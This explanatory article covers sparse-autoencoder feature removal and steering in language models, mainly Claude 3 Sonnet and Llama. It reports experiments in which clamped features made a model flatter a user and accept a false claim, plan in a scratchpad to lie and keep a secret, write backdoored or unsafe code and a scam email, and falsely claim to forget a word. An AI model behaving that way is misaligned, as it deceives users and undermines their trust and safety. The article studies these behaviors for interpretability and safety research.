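# Removing safety-labeled features from language models: does the behavior go away?

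## What it means to remove a feature, and what removal can prove

Feature removal is an experimental technique in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A researcher picks a component of a language model's internal activity, usually called a feature, that correlates with some behavior, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. The researcher then deletes that feature while the model runs and checks whether the behavior stops. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few active features out of thousands or millions.

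Some features have safety-related labels, such as "deception", "refusal" and "sycophancy" (telling people what they want to hear). If all of a model's lies depended on one feature labeled "deception", a developer could stop the lies by deleting it. Researchers have tried such deletions on Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. In a more familiar experiment, researchers turn a feature up to see whether the behavior appears. The two experiments answer different questions, and "deleting a feature" can mean several operations that affect the model differently.

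### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any layer, the model's activity at a token is a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer adds its own contribution to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Single numbers in the list seldom correspond to anything a person could name, so interpretability researchers look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, and the model adds more or less of it depending on the text.

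An SAE learns a large stock of such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their SAE works in two steps. An encoder computes an activation for every feature i from the vector x:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + βᵢ)

Here wᵢ and βᵢ are quantities that the SAE learned in training, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Because of the maximum, an activation never falls below zero, and for most features on most tokens it is exactly zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation, on top of a fixed vector b, the bias. This sum is the reconstruction of x. It is never perfect, so the full accounting, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set out in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,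 needs a remainder:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and for simplicity we assume throughout that it has length 1. The reconstruction error e is the part of x that the bias and the features do not account for.

The SAE is trained to keep both its squared error and the sum of its activations small. This objective doesn't take into account how the language model later uses x. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35 percent in e.

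The remainder, or error, e can also affect what a model does. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, Marks and colleagues found that the errors made up between 1 and 15 percent of the variance, yet deleting those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A behavior may therefore depend partly on e, where no feature has a label for it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes a check for this, using GPT-2 Small and sentences to complete such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The check replaces the activity of the relevant components with its average over all the prompts plus e, which removes whatever the features had captured about the particular sentence. If the model then prefers "Mary" more strongly than it does with the average alone, e was carrying part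 of the answer.

### Labels describe what turns a feature on

Training gives each feature a number and a direction, but no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask another language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the label, so it describes only the inputs that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues warn that such examples "do not establish causal links to model behaviors", because a feature could respond reliably to some topic and have no function.

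Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how well labels of this kind describe a feature's effect on the output. They amplified a feature and collected the text that the model then wrote, and did the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge model then had to pick which of the three batches of text matched the first feature's label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked correctly about 49 percent of the time with the usual labels, and about 56 percent with labels written from the words that a feature's direction makes more likely. The second kind of label was worse at describing which texts activate the feature. One feature in the paper is active mainly on sentences about business competition, so someone who knew only those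 texts might call it "finance", but its effect is to promote talk of war.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar case, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features labeled "AI self-disclaimer". The text instead switched to a contemplative voice in a small Qwen model and to a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B.

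A feature's activation strength is also a poor predictor of what removing it will do. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature on two prompts and found a correlation of only 0.12 between activation and effect. On one of the prompts, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show a similar mismatch between a feature's rank and its effect, using Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked as most relevant barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature had a larger effect, although the edit to the model's activity was only a quarter of the size, and it raised the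 probability from 0.349 to 0.403 when a reader of the ranking would have expected a drop.

None of this makes labels worthless. A label is a hypothesis about a feature's role, and testing it takes an intervention.

### Six interventions and how they differ

Take a single feature with activation f and direction d. The most direct removal subtracts the feature's own contribution and touches nothing else:

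x′ = x − f·d

This is zero ablation with the error term left in place. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies it to whole sets of features at every token. The size of the edit varies from token to token because f does.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used another method in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They encoded x, set the chosen features to zero, decoded, and gave the model the edited reconstruction in place of x. For one feature, this amounts to x′ = x − f·d − e. This removes both the feature and the reconstruction error, so either removal could be responsible if the behavior changes. An experimenter can separate the two effects by also running the model on the unedited reconstruction, x − e, and comparing the results.

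Mean ablation sets the feature to its average value m over some body of text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning for most quantities inside a network. This argument is weaker for SAE features, which are normally zero. The choice of texts for the average matters more. If they all elicit flattery, m is the feature's usual value during flattery, and mean ablation leaves the feature roughly unchanged.

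Projection removes everything in x that lies along d, whatever its origin: x′ = x − (x·d)·d. The SAE equation shows how this differs from zero ablation. Multiplying it by d gives

x·d = f + b·d + e·d + (the overlap of every other active feature with d)

Only the f term comes from the feature. SAE directions are not all at right angles, so the last term is seldom zero. Suppose the feature is off, while another feature has an activation of 4 and a direction that overlaps with d by 0.25. Zero ablation then changes nothing, but projection still removes 1 unit along d. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the projected vector is not guaranteed to be one the model can use, and reports that the model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense under this procedure.

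Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value c, x′ = x + (c − f)·d. Clamping to c = 0 is equivalent to zero ablation. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token, kept the error term, and measured c in multiples of the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data. They usually stayed between −10 and 10; at ±100 the model tended to repeat a single token endlessly. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, so a negative c has no counterpart in normal operation, but it can still have orderly effects. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet faulty code and clamped a "code error" feature to −5, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

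Steering, finally, adds a fixed multiple of the direction, x′ = x + α·d, with no regard to f.

| Intervention | New activity x′ | Effect when the feature is off (f = 0) | Reconstruction error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x − f·d | none | stays |
| Substituting the edited reconstruction | x − f·d − e | removes e | goes |
| Mean ablation | x + (m − f)·d | adds m·d | stays |
| Projection | x − (x·d)·d | removes anything else along d | loses its part along d |
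| Clamping to c | x + (c − f)·d | adds c·d | stays |
| Steering | x + α·d | adds α·d | stays |

The third column matters for claims that a feature "controls" a behavior. On a prompt where the feature is off, zero ablation does nothing, but negative steering and negative clamping still push the model along a direction it was not using. If the behavior then stops, the push stopped it, since the inactive feature could not have been contributing. All of these methods suppress a feature in some sense, but only those that take out activation that was already present are removals.

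For small edits on a single prompt, turning a feature up and removing it have opposite effects. Guo and colleagues use a first-order approximation, in which an edit changes some output measure F by roughly the edit multiplied by the gradient g. The gradient measures how F responds to a slight nudge of each entry of x. Steering by α changes F by about α(d·g) and zero ablation changes it by about −f(d·g), so both depend on the same slope, d·g. This symmetry can fail in practice because experimenters usually amplify a feature on prompts where it is off and ablate it on prompts where it is on, and the slope can differ between prompts. The edits are also large, and the slope changes along the way.

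### Sufficient and necessary

A feature is sufficient for a behavior if turning it up produces the behavior. It is necessary if removing it stops the behavior in cases where the behavior would otherwise have occurred.

A feature can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a model flatters the user whenever the activations of two features, a and b, add up to more than 1. On a prompt that invites flattery, a = b = 1.5, so the sum is 3 and the model flatters. Removing a lowers the sum to 1.5, which is still above 1, so the model still flatters and a is not necessary. The same is true of b. On a neutral prompt, a = b = 0 and the model does not flatter, but clamping a to 5 raises the sum to 5 and produces flattery, so a is sufficient. Removing both features from the flattering prompt lowers the sum to 0 and ends the flattery, so the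 model needs at least one of them to flatter on that prompt.

In the same toy model, clamping a feature to a negative value can stop a behavior even when the model doesn't need that feature to produce it. Clamping a to −5 on the flattering prompt lowers the sum to −3.5 and stops the flattery. The model didn't need a, because the flattery continued when a was simply removed. The flattery stopped because the negative value canceled b, and any clamp at or below −0.5 would also have stopped it.

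Whether a feature is necessary can also depend on the prompt. If another prompt gives a = 1.5 and b = 0, removing a does end the flattery there. Under a different rule, where the model flattered only when a and b were each above 1, removing either would stop the flattery, but turning up a alone on a neutral prompt would not produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with logic gates. Neither kind of result implies the other, because under an OR gate restoring one input restores the behavior but removing one doesn't stop it, while under an AND gate removing one input stops the behavior but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

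Joint necessity also occurs in practice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's performance on unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. Such redundancy is one of the main reasons a behavior may survive the removal of its feature. Another is that later parts of a model can compensate for what an earlier part has lost.

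Amplification is also imperfect evidence, because a model can respond to an added signal that its own processing would never produce in that situation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a direction by hand may bypass the upstream computation that would normally activate the feature.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat inferring that a feature is necessary from evidence that it is sufficient as one of the field's standard errors. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. In their account, calling a feature necessary is a counterfactual claim that the output for a particular prompt would have been different without it. An average shift over many prompts does not establish that. They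 also hold that such a claim needs a model of what stays fixed when the feature is removed.

That last requirement is strict, but it is easier to meet with language models than with most subjects of causal research. A researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random seed, once with the feature and once without it, which nobody can do with a patient in a drug trial. Removing the feature can mean setting it to zero, replacing it with its average value, or projecting it out. Each operation answers a slightly different question, so a claim that the feature is necessary applies only to the operation used.

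Removing a feature can also weaken a behavior without stopping it. In the toy model, removing *a* halves the sum from 3 to 1.5, but counting flattering answers would show no change. A graded measure, such as the probability of particular words, would show the drop. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a graded measure. It studies features that respond to one specific token, in eight combinations of model and SAE, and ablates each feature where it is active. The model's score for the corresponding token fell in all eight, and the damage was 13 to 30 times as large in late layers as in early ones. This is good evidence that the features contribute, but a lower score for one token does not show that they are necessary in the stronger sense, that the behavior stops without them.

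### What a sound removal test needs

An experiment must meet several conditions to show whether a model needs a feature, and many published experiments meet only some.

- A prompt on which the behavior occurs. Removing a deception feature from a model that was going to tell the truth proves nothing. Joad and colleagues sorted their prompts in advance by what the unmodified model did with them: harmful requests that it refused, harmful requests that it answered, and the same for harmless requests. Only the prompts that the model refuses at the outset can show whether refusal disappears.

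- A feature that is active on that prompt, at the tokens where the experimenter intervenes. Otherwise zero ablation is an empty gesture, and an unchanged behavior says nothing about the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on a toy model, keeps the two sides apart by design: it ablates on inputs where the feature is on and steers on inputs where it is off.

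- A random-feature control, meaning the same intervention on unrelated features. Disturbing a network almost anywhere can change its output, so the effect has to exceed what an arbitrary disturbance would cause. For steering, Joad and colleagues used random sets of features of the same size, and random directions. Ablation needs more care. A feature picked at random out of millions is almost certainly off, so ablating it changes nothing, and any real effect looks impressive beside it. A fair control is active on the same prompts and makes an edit of similar size.

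- A measure of the model's other abilities. A model that can no longer write coherent sentences has also stopped flattering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) points to earlier work in which steering SAE features improved safety behavior and degraded unrelated capabilities.

- Several strengths, wherever the method has a strength to vary. Too weak an intervention misses a real effect and too strong a one wrecks the model; between them lies the usable range, if there is one, where the behavior changes and other abilities show no clear damage. Raw numbers do not carry over from one model to another. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with a multiple of 100 and Llama 3 8B with 2.5. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got round the problem by adjusting each feature's strength until the model's predictions for the next word had shifted by a set amount. Zero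 ablation has no such dial, but an experimenter can vary how many features go at once, which is also the way to find joint necessity.

- A measure of the behavior's substance as well as its wording. Joad and colleagues steered models along eleven different refusal directions and got broadly similar refusal rates in quite different words: some answers cited safety or the law, others professed confusion, others stressed that the model is not human. A count of stock phrases would have treated these as different behaviors. The opposite mistake is more dangerous in a removal test. A model that stops gushing over a user's business plan but still endorses its false sales figures has lost the vocabulary of flattery and kept the flattery, and a classifier that looks for compliments would score the removal as a success.

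## Claude 3 Sonnet: what amplifying flattery and secrecy features showed

The best-known experiments on safety-labeled features come from Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. In most of them, the researchers amplified a feature with a worrying label far beyond its normal range and watched the model misbehave. Hardly any of the experiments removed such a feature. The researchers did remove features from the same model, but on prompts about a sad man and a basketball player.

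### Finding the features

The researchers trained their three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million features were ever active. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, although the researchers ran most of their steering experiments on such conversations.

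To find safety features, the researchers wrote prompts on a topic, noted which features were most active, and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. They skimmed the candidates using labels mostly written by Claude. An appendix lists dozens of the resulting features under headings such as power-seeking and deception. Two of the entries are "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done" and "References to entities that are deceived".

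These labels describe texts about deception. Any model trained on novels needs some way to represent lying in order to follow their plots. Templeton and colleagues therefore distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. The existence of a deception feature is evidence only that the model knows about lies.

### Turning the features up

To find out whether the features could affect behavior, the researchers clamped them to several times their observed maximum.

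The "sycophantic praise" feature responds to compliments such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". In the test, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replies that the saying dates back to at least the 1800s. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius". The change affected more than Claude's wording, because Claude also accepted the false claim instead of correcting it.

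The researchers also set the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum and gave the model a scratchpad, where it could reason in writing before answering. In the scratchpad, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

Amplifying the "unsafe code" feature produced a subtler fault, a buffer overflow, which is a common kind of security hole. The model had to write a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into a new block of memory. The normal model reserves the 14 bytes this needs, 13 for the characters and one for an end marker. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, the model reserved only 13, so the copy ran past the end of the block. The program also never released the memory. Amplifying a related feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) made the model write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. The code included helpful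 comments and a variable named socket_backdoor.

Claude normally refuses a bare request to write an email asking someone for money. The "scam email" feature needed a higher setting to change this, and at 10 times its maximum the model wrote an urgent plea for $1,000,000 that promised repayment with interest. The most extreme example used a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, and the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for that abuse. Templeton and colleagues compare this to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist, and add that it does not mean the model would say such things in normal operation.

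These are single examples, but they are good evidence that amplifying the features is enough to produce the behavior, at those strengths and on those prompts. They could not show whether the features are needed for it, because without the clamp Claude corrected the user, wrote sound code and refused to write the scam, so there was no bad behavior that removing a feature could stop.

In its announcement of the research, Anthropic similarly says that the flattery feature's presence means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be. Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that the changes in behavior confirm that the features help cause the model's behavior, and that the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because clamping a feature at 5 times its maximum may reveal little about how the model uses it at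 ordinary levels.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is typically active together with several related ones, and clamping changes only one. If they are right, ordinary flattery probably involves a group of features, and the others might sustain it after a researcher removed one.

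### Turning features down

In two of the demonstrations, the researchers suppressed a feature instead of amplifying it. In one, they set the "code error" feature to −5 times its maximum, and Claude overlooked a bug. When they added a fresh input line to the end of the same prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly. They call this second result delicate because it depends on details of the prompt.

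The other concerns a feature that is active on a wide range of prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant. When asked who it is, Claude normally says it is an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature set to −2 times its maximum, it answered "I am a person who is here to help you." Templeton and colleagues take this as one piece of evidence that the feature plays an important role in the model's assistant persona. It probably does play some role, though the offer of help suggests that part of the persona survived. But a setting of −2 goes well past removing the feature, and it may have canceled what other features contribute. The paper doesn't report a run with the feature at exactly zero, which would have helped settle the matter.

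Neither the main text nor the appendices describe setting any safety feature to zero. The most relevant experiment, in an appendix, compares steering with an SAE feature to steering with a direction found by subtracting the model's activity on one or two examples without the concept from its activity on examples with it. The researchers chose seven cases in which the SAE feature had already worked. In five of them, including secrecy and sycophancy, the simpler direction failed to steer the model usefully, and in the other two it did about as well as the feature. The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand and do not claim that the comparison was systematic. It suggests that SAE features are useful for steering when examples are scarce, but it did not test whether the model depends on them.

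### The word that Claude claimed to forget

In one demonstration, the unmodified model did say something false. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it said it had. A language model can't forget a word on request, because the word remains in the text it processes at every step.

The researchers then noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

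Templeton and colleagues present this as a case study in detecting and correcting deception. The correction worked in two ways, but they didn't turn down any deception features, so the experiment doesn't identify what caused the false claim. Claude may have represented the claim as false and made it anyway, treated the request as a game, or lacked accurate information about its own memory, in which case the claim was a mistake rather than a lie. The accurate explanation Claude gave under the clamp counts against the last possibility, though not decisively, since a push toward honesty could make a model more willing to admit limitations of any kind.

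A removal test could have narrowed this down. The researchers had features labeled as related to pretending and lying. They could have set to zero any that were active just before the false claim, then compared the result with zeroing unrelated active features of similar strength. If the claim had disappeared only when the pretending and lying features were removed, that would have been direct evidence that the model needed a deception feature to make it.

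The conflict feature is another example of how activation can mislead people about which features to remove. Turning it up made Claude more truthful, so if it has the same direction of effect at ordinary levels, deleting it would have made the false claim more likely. Someone searching for the cause of the false claim might well have deleted it anyway, because it was active while Claude was making the claim and "internal conflict" sounds like something that would accompany lying.

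### Where the researchers did use ablation

Templeton and colleagues removed features to find out which ones the model uses as intermediate steps in an inference. They set one feature to zero at one token and measured how much the gap between the model's scores for two possible next words changed. This takes a separate run of the model for every active feature at every position, so they often screened features first with attribution, an estimate that takes less computation. Attribution is the first-order approximation, f(d·g), to the effect of removal on the score gap.

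For two prompts, they skipped the screening and ablated every active feature to check the attribution estimate. Attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for activation.

The first prompt was `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`. The two features whose removal most affected the score gap between "sad" and "happy" were one for a need to be alone, active from the word "alone" onward, and one for sadness, active on "John feels". The prompt never mentions sadness, so the model had apparently inferred the emotion by the middle layer and was using it. Ranking features by activation was less informative. It put features for the start of the text at the top, and features for the words "be" and "alone" above the one for sadness.

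The second prompt was about Kobe Bryant and the state capital, and "Sacramento" was scored against "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, close to the chain of facts a person would use. Three of these would have been hard to find by activation, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Attribution was a much better guide, with eight of its top ten features among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the top ten by activation.

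The researchers then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, for which the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to work out the state and its capital. This is a useful check because features that merely accompany mentions of Bryant would probably have mattered about equally in both questions.

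These ablations are much better evidence about what the model uses than the clamps on safety features, because the model was already inclined toward the right answer, the features were active, and every other active feature served as a comparison. However, Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked, and report that other choices of alternative answer could bring up vaguer features, for trivia questions or geography in general. They also give their results as shifts in a score gap, which show that the California feature contributed to "Sacramento" but not whether Claude would have answered differently without it.

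The paper's closest result to a safety-related removal is an attribution estimate for a refusal. The researchers asked Claude how to synthesize methamphetamine and started its reply with the word "I". For the next word, "cannot", the feature with the highest attribution is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. By this estimate, removing it would weaken the refusal more than removing any other single feature, but the researchers don't report the ablation itself. If the estimate is right, deleting a feature for harmful content could make the model less safe, because the model uses the feature to recognize what it should refuse. The scam feature may be similar. Anthropic presumes that it helps Claude spot scam emails and warn users about them, so removing it might reduce that ability.

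Templeton and colleagues write that many features are plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show this for any of them. A later study of the same model measured more systematically how far researchers can adjust features before the model's abilities suffer.

### Why removal would have been harder than amplification

These SAEs would have limited even a well-designed removal test. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest SAE. Information can be present without a feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Features also split as SAEs grow. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The sycophantic praise feature comes from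 the smallest SAE, so the larger ones may well split it too, and removing one of the pieces would leave the others in place. These limits matter little for amplification, which needs only one working feature.

Labels don't always fit their features, which is a bigger problem for removal than for amplification. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade how well roughly 1,000 passages matched the label for each of several features. Passages with strong activations matched very well, and those with weak activations less so. The researchers find this tolerable because the largest activations have the most influence on behavior. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. According to this critique, most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has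 nothing to do with the bridge. Clamping a feature at 5 times its maximum works at the strong end, where the label fits best, while ablation removes every activation, including weak ones in contexts that the label doesn't mention.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how well the approach works on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs for all 32 layers, and the basic results held up. Steering features in the middle layers gave the best control, while steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output and steering in late layers had little effect. Some feature labels were wrong, however, and two of the paper's examples turn a feature down on a prompt where it would normally matter.

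One is a middle-layer feature for coffee. Given a sentence about a part of the Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the model normally continues with "100% Arabica coffee". With the feature at a strength of −2, it wrote "100% natural" and went on about vitamins and protein. The topic disappeared, but by the paper's description of the method, −1 would cancel the feature exactly, so −2 pushes it below zero. The other is a feature near the end of the network that was also labeled as being about coffee but turned out to respond to the letters "coff". Given the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the unmodified model wrote about a coffin. With the feature at −20, it used other words instead, such as "casket".

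Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, and Llama's SAEs are far smaller than Claude's, so the results do not show that Claude's safety labels are wrong. But the funeral sentence is a small example of suppression removing a word but not its meaning.

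## Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet: how far a feature can be turned before the model gets worse

Five months after the first demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used single examples, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the same model with benchmarks. Esin Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, and measured both the model's biases and its general abilities. They removed none of the features, but their experiment addresses a problem that any suppression experiment also has: a large enough edit changes behavior simply by damaging the model.

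### The range in which abilities held

The features come from the largest of the three SAEs described in the previous section. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists features for gender stereotypes, racism, ageism, left-wing politics and political neutrality, along with three for agreement or empathy, one for refusal and one for Asian food. The benchmarks did not measure flattery or refusal, so the results don't show how the agreement and refusal features affect those behaviors.

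The researchers steered the model throughout the prompt, including the user's question. They tried nine strengths, or steering factors, between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They sampled only ten answers per question, which made the scores noisy, especially near a factor of 0.

The researchers measured the model's ability with MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped steeply outside that range. PubMedQA gave a similar range for most of the features. The researchers call this range a "sweet spot" and were surprised that such different features shared it. This would make sense if the damage depended more on how far a feature was turned than on which feature it was.

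In one example from the appendix, the researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they steered a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude offered six completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote one completion with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

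Ronge and colleagues object that a flat accuracy curve shows only that steering did no harm. The range could look wide because the features have hardly any influence on the model, and so barely affect its exam scores. But some of the 29 features changed Claude's answers a great deal within the range, so the objection does not apply to them.

### Effects on the intended bias and on others

The largest changes came on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Increasing the factor from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points for a feature for anti-abortion views, and lowered it by 47 points for a feature for left-wing ideology. The left-wing feature also cut anti-immigration answers from 25 percent to almost none. These effects match the features' labels.

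Other results fit the labels less well. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9. A political neutrality feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. It also raised anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, which the researchers read as neutrality. But if the questions have two options, a model that answers at random would also score about 50 percent, so this measure cannot distinguish a balanced model from a degraded one.

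The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of bias. It asks about people in short scenarios and records how often the model relies on a stereotype. Moving the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent, although the label might suggest that bias would fall. The researchers suggest that the steered model may overemphasize gender in its answers. They also point out that the label doesn't reveal whether the feature will increase or decrease discrimination.

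The "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" features looked more useful, because raising either one tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall score by about 3 percent, age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy somewhat, possibly because some BBQ questions give enough information to determine the answer, and a model that more often avoids judging anyone will get some of these wrong.

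Prompting can also have unintended effects. In a small comparison, the researchers told Claude what to think in the prompt instead of steering its features. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13 to 83 percent depending on what the prompt said about abortion, a wider range than any reported for a feature. The share of anti-immigration answers also ranged from 16 to 51 percent, although the prompts did not mention immigration. Claude's training text presumably links these opinions, so even a precise intervention on one may shift the other.

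### Why a negative factor is not removal

Steering a feature to −5 subtracts the same amount at every token, whatever the feature's activation there, which is different from removing it. At 0 on this scale, the model is unmodified and the feature still works as usual.

Suppose a feature's activation at some token is 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the highest activation observed. If the steering factors use this scale, as they did in the earlier Claude experiments, removing the feature means subtracting 0.4. A factor of −5 would subtract 5 and leave −4.6, which is 4.6 times as far from zero as the highest activation observed. On this scale, the factors that would cancel a feature at its normal strengths all lie between 0 and −1, where the scores were noisiest.

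Anthropic notes that the gender bias awareness feature may not be active on questions about age. Where it is inactive, any change in age bias comes from the added direction and is not evidence that Claude normally uses the feature to answer such questions. Most of the reported changes are also measured from −5 to 5, so they combine the effect of lowering a feature with the effect of raising it.

The researchers mention removal only as future work. They suspect that adding a direction can put the model into extreme or "ungrammatical" internal states, and they suggest projection as one alternative.

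### Narrower and less regular ranges in Llama

In other models too, steering does more harm than good outside a certain range of strengths, but that range varies more than the Claude results suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found that some features work at a strength of 2 while others need 10 or 15, and that the strength needed also differs between layers. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee as its favorite drink at a strength of 5, but at 6 its first choice was tea, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. A tennis feature had no stable effect at low strength. The model named baseball as its favorite sport without steering, soccer at a strength of 1, and tennis only at 2.

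Turning features down also caused problems. One feature has a label about exposure to hazards and influential experiences, but it responds to the word "exposure" in any context. At −10, the model no longer mentioned safety glasses in a passage about chemical experiments. On a prompt about photography, it didn't use the word "exposure" and wrote that both faster and slower shutter speeds make a picture blurry. The unmodified model also made a mistake about shutter speed, so the error is weak evidence of damage, but the suppression clearly affected a subject the label doesn't mention.

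The range of usable strengths can be narrow even for a feature that fits its label. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a middle-layer feature for the Eiffel Tower, and adding its direction can make the model bring up the tower in answers on any subject. The best strength is about half the typical size of the activity at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest observed activation. At much lower strengths the model doesn't mention the tower, and at much higher strengths it repeats itself. The limits also depend on the prompt. At a strength of 11, the model works the tower into a list of business ideas but answers "Who are you?" with gibberish. At 8, it answers "Who are you?" coherently, describing itself as a large metal structure, but the business ideas show no obvious change. Clamping the feature produces more references to the tower than adding the direction does, with no loss of fluency.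 But the settings that Anthropic used on Claude, 5 to 10 times the observed maximum, would almost always make this model produce gibberish.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance models lose when steered with Auto Steer, a ready-made tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The tool takes a description such as "be funny", selects several SAE features and sets their strengths automatically. The researchers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 such descriptions, and asked each steered model 171 MMLU questions. They also tried simply adding the description to the prompt. A judge model rated how well the answers matched the description and how coherent they were, both on five-point scales.

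| | Match with description | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

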